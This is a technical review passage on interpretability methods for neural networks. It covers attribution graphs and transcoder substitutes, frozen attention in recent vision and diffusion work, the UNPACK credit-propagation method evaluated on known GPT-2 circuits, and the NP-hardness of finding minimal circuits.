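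The training objective encourages such shortcuts, because a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little extra penalty. The online account of this work reports signs of the same problem in language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in these models. One reader objected that a wrong sequence of steps matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which the experiment did not test.

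*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model's weights but kept the old transcoder as the model's substitute. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. The error nodes made up for the outdated transcoder, so the reconstruction stayed exact despite the mismatch, which the drop in replacement score revealed.

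*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute, and that matching outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same output. But it also acknowledges the best reply, that researchers measure the effects of their interventions on the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model normally answers "Austin". After researchers replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones, the original model answered "Sacramento". A substitute with no relation to the model's computation would be unlikely to predict this.

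The two positions apply to different claims. The interventions give good evidence that particular features affect particular answers in the original model. They give much weaker evidence for the whole graph, including its exact edge weights and order of steps, because the graph describes a partly linear substitute for the model on one prompt. Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts interpretability tools, reports that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings, but those groups used the same kind of substitute, so their results don't settle the matter.

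### Attention patterns in newer graphs

Frozen attention limits these graphs even where the transcoders work well. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified B as correct. Interventions revealed that "correct answer" features played a crucial role, probably by directing attention to the right option.

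Graphs published in 2026 still hold attention patterns fixed, including graphs for models that process images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3-4B, which answers questions about pictures. They froze the attention patterns and normalization factors. They ran their interventions with the transcoders replacing the model's MLP layers, so the experiments test how the modified model behaves and provide little evidence about the original.

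Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method in *DifFRACT* to FLUX.1, a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image over several steps. Each graph explains one feature at one image position and one step. With attention and denominators frozen, the graph's contributions add up exactly to the feature's preactivation, apart from a constant. A typical graph for an image feature had about 10,000 nodes, too many to run a backward pass for each, so the researchers expanded the most influential nodes first and stopped after 1,000 passes, which took about 40 minutes.

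Their interventions were more demanding than those of Yang and colleagues. They replaced only the MLP layer containing the altered feature, allowed attention to change, and judged the final image. In some tests, they tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual color. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. These results support using the graph to find useful features, even though its edges ignore changes in attention.

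A graph can also explain the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the residual stream, instead of an output token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced such scores, again with attention and normalization frozen. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed that token every time and lowered the score only to 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the corresponding features barely affected the truthfulness score.

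*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies what a reasoning model has learned beyond its base model. Its features represent only the difference between the two models, and it uses relevance propagation to trace influence through the base model's MLP layers. An edge between features therefore includes paths through ordinary neurons, but its value depends on the propagation rule.

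Attention patterns remain the main gap. Kamath and colleagues use pair terms to explain the attention scores in a separate calculation. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with many simpler heads, only a few of which are active on each token, but queries and keys still determine where these heads attend. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that most of its attention weights become zero. The modified GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. This simplifies the routes but does not explain why the remaining weights are there.

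### UNPACK

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) send credit through queries and keys as well as values, without training a substitute for any part of the network. Their method, UNPACK, treats attention heads and MLP layers as the same kind of operation, φ(S)U, where φ turns scores S into weights on the values U. In a head, φ is the softmax and the values come from earlier positions. In an MLP layer, φ is the activation function and each neuron's value is its fixed output vector.

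The nodes of the graph are the heads, the MLP layers and the token embeddings. After one forward pass, UNPACK works backward:

1. Give each component credit equal to its direct contribution to the chosen logit, measured relative to the average logit and with the final denominator frozen.
2. Divide a component's credit among the positions or neurons it selected, according to how much each contributed to the component's output. For components that receive credit directly from the logit, count only the contribution in the logit's direction.
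3. Divide each share among the earlier components that produced the score or the value. For an MLP neuron, only the score depends on earlier components. For a head, send one third through the keys, one third through the queries and one third through the values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

The equal split of a head's credit among its queries, keys and values is a convention. A head that attended to the same position on every prompt would still pass two thirds of its credit to its queries and keys. Chen and colleagues varied other choices in the method but report no test of different weights for the three branches.

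Dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions is also unstable. Contributions of 3 and −2 sum to 1, so one unit of credit would be split into 3 and −2, and the amounts could keep growing at every layer. UNPACK therefore keeps the denominator at or above 0.8 times the total absolute contribution, which in this example is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The shares become 0.75 and −0.5, which sum to 0.25, so three quarters of the credit is lost. Without this limit, the token scores were no better than chance. With a factor of 1 instead of 0.8, UNPACK would use the same denominators as the influence score of Ameisen and colleagues but keep the signs.

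To test the edges, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each component affects the scores inside later heads and MLP layers. They then subtracted the component's output from the inputs of all later heads, or of all later MLP layers, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the two measurements had an average rank correlation within a layer of 0.72 to 0.86 for heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers. This tests only single edges, before any credit moves backward, so it does not validate the path sums. They also did not compare edge strength with a simpler predictor, such as the length of each component's output vector.

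The paths face a different test. Wang and colleagues had used path patching to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small for the task of naming the person mentioned only once. In this circuit, name-mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads stop them from copying the repeated one. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition. UNPACK ranked the heads that feed each group, separately for queries, keys and values:

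| Receiving heads | Branch | Expected source | Median rank without layer-0 heads | Found in | Median rank with layer-0 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name-mover | Queries | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| S-inhibition | Values | Duplicate-token | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| S-inhibition | Values | Induction | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Induction | Keys | Previous-token | 3 | 98% | 7 |

The percentages also exclude heads in the first layer (layer 0). The method finds the right branch as well as the right heads. For example, S-inhibition heads ranked only tenth among the keys of the name-mover heads and appeared in 48% of cases.

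The last column shows where credit and causal effect differ. Layer-0 heads receive a lot of credit on every prompt. Chen and colleagues compared the task with control prompts in which no name repeats. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 supplied 4.4% of the credit entering the S-inhibition heads on the task but only 0.2% on the controls, while one in layer 0 supplied 10.8% on the task and 14.7% on the controls. Path patching measures what changes between two prompts, so a component that contributes the same to both has no effect. UNPACK is applied to one prompt at a time, so it counts such a constant contribution in full.

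A second circuit helps GPT-2 Small complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number larger than 32. The best-ranked member of each expected group had a median rank between 4 and 10. This improved to between 2 and 3.5 when Chen and colleagues excluded the layer-0 components and the embedding. They had no matching control prompts for this task, so they couldn't check whether those components were also a constant background here.

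UNPACK's score for a token is the sum over all paths that end at that token. On 300 sentences, Chen and colleagues removed tokens in order of importance, as in the tests of AttnLRP described earlier, and measured the area between the two probability curves. UNPACK scored 0.085, AttnLRP 0.066 and CP-LRP 0.049. Information Flow Routes, which uses only nonnegative scores and ignores which token the model is predicting, scored 0.084. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer signed paths, although the signs are needed to show that one token suppresses another.

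The method computes these token totals exactly by dynamic programming on the graph. It cannot list every path through the same graph, so it drops any credit below 0.001 when listing paths. If a token received its credit through 1,000 paths of 0.0005 each, its total would be 0.5, but none of these paths would appear in the list.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Pruning by influence or credit produces a small graph, but not necessarily the smallest one that preserves the output. Finding the smallest circuit can require solving the set cover problem, which is NP-hard for reasons unrelated to the number of paths. For example, suppose a network has one hidden node for each of several sets and outputs 1 if the active sets together cover all six elements. If we can switch off only these set nodes, the smallest circuit that preserves the output is the smallest collection of sets that covers all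 six.

Ranking the nodes one at a time can fail. Among the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, the last covers the most elements, but a circuit that includes it needs all three sets to cover all six elements, while the first two are enough by themselves.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many versions of the circuit discovery problem for MLPs. They proved that many are intractable and that several remain so even if an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already argued that this difficulty would remain even if researchers overcame every practical obstacle to studying a network. The intractability proofs concern the worst case, so they don't rule out methods that work well on the networks people train,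 but no efficient method can guarantee the smallest circuit for every network unless P = NP.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier problems. One is to find a working circuit with at least one component whose removal breaks it. If we remove components from the full network one at a time, in any order, some removal must break it, because the full network works and the empty one does not. A binary search finds such a removal in about log₂ n tests for n components, or eight for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. The circuit just before that removal works and contains a necessary component, but it may still be almost as large as the whole network.
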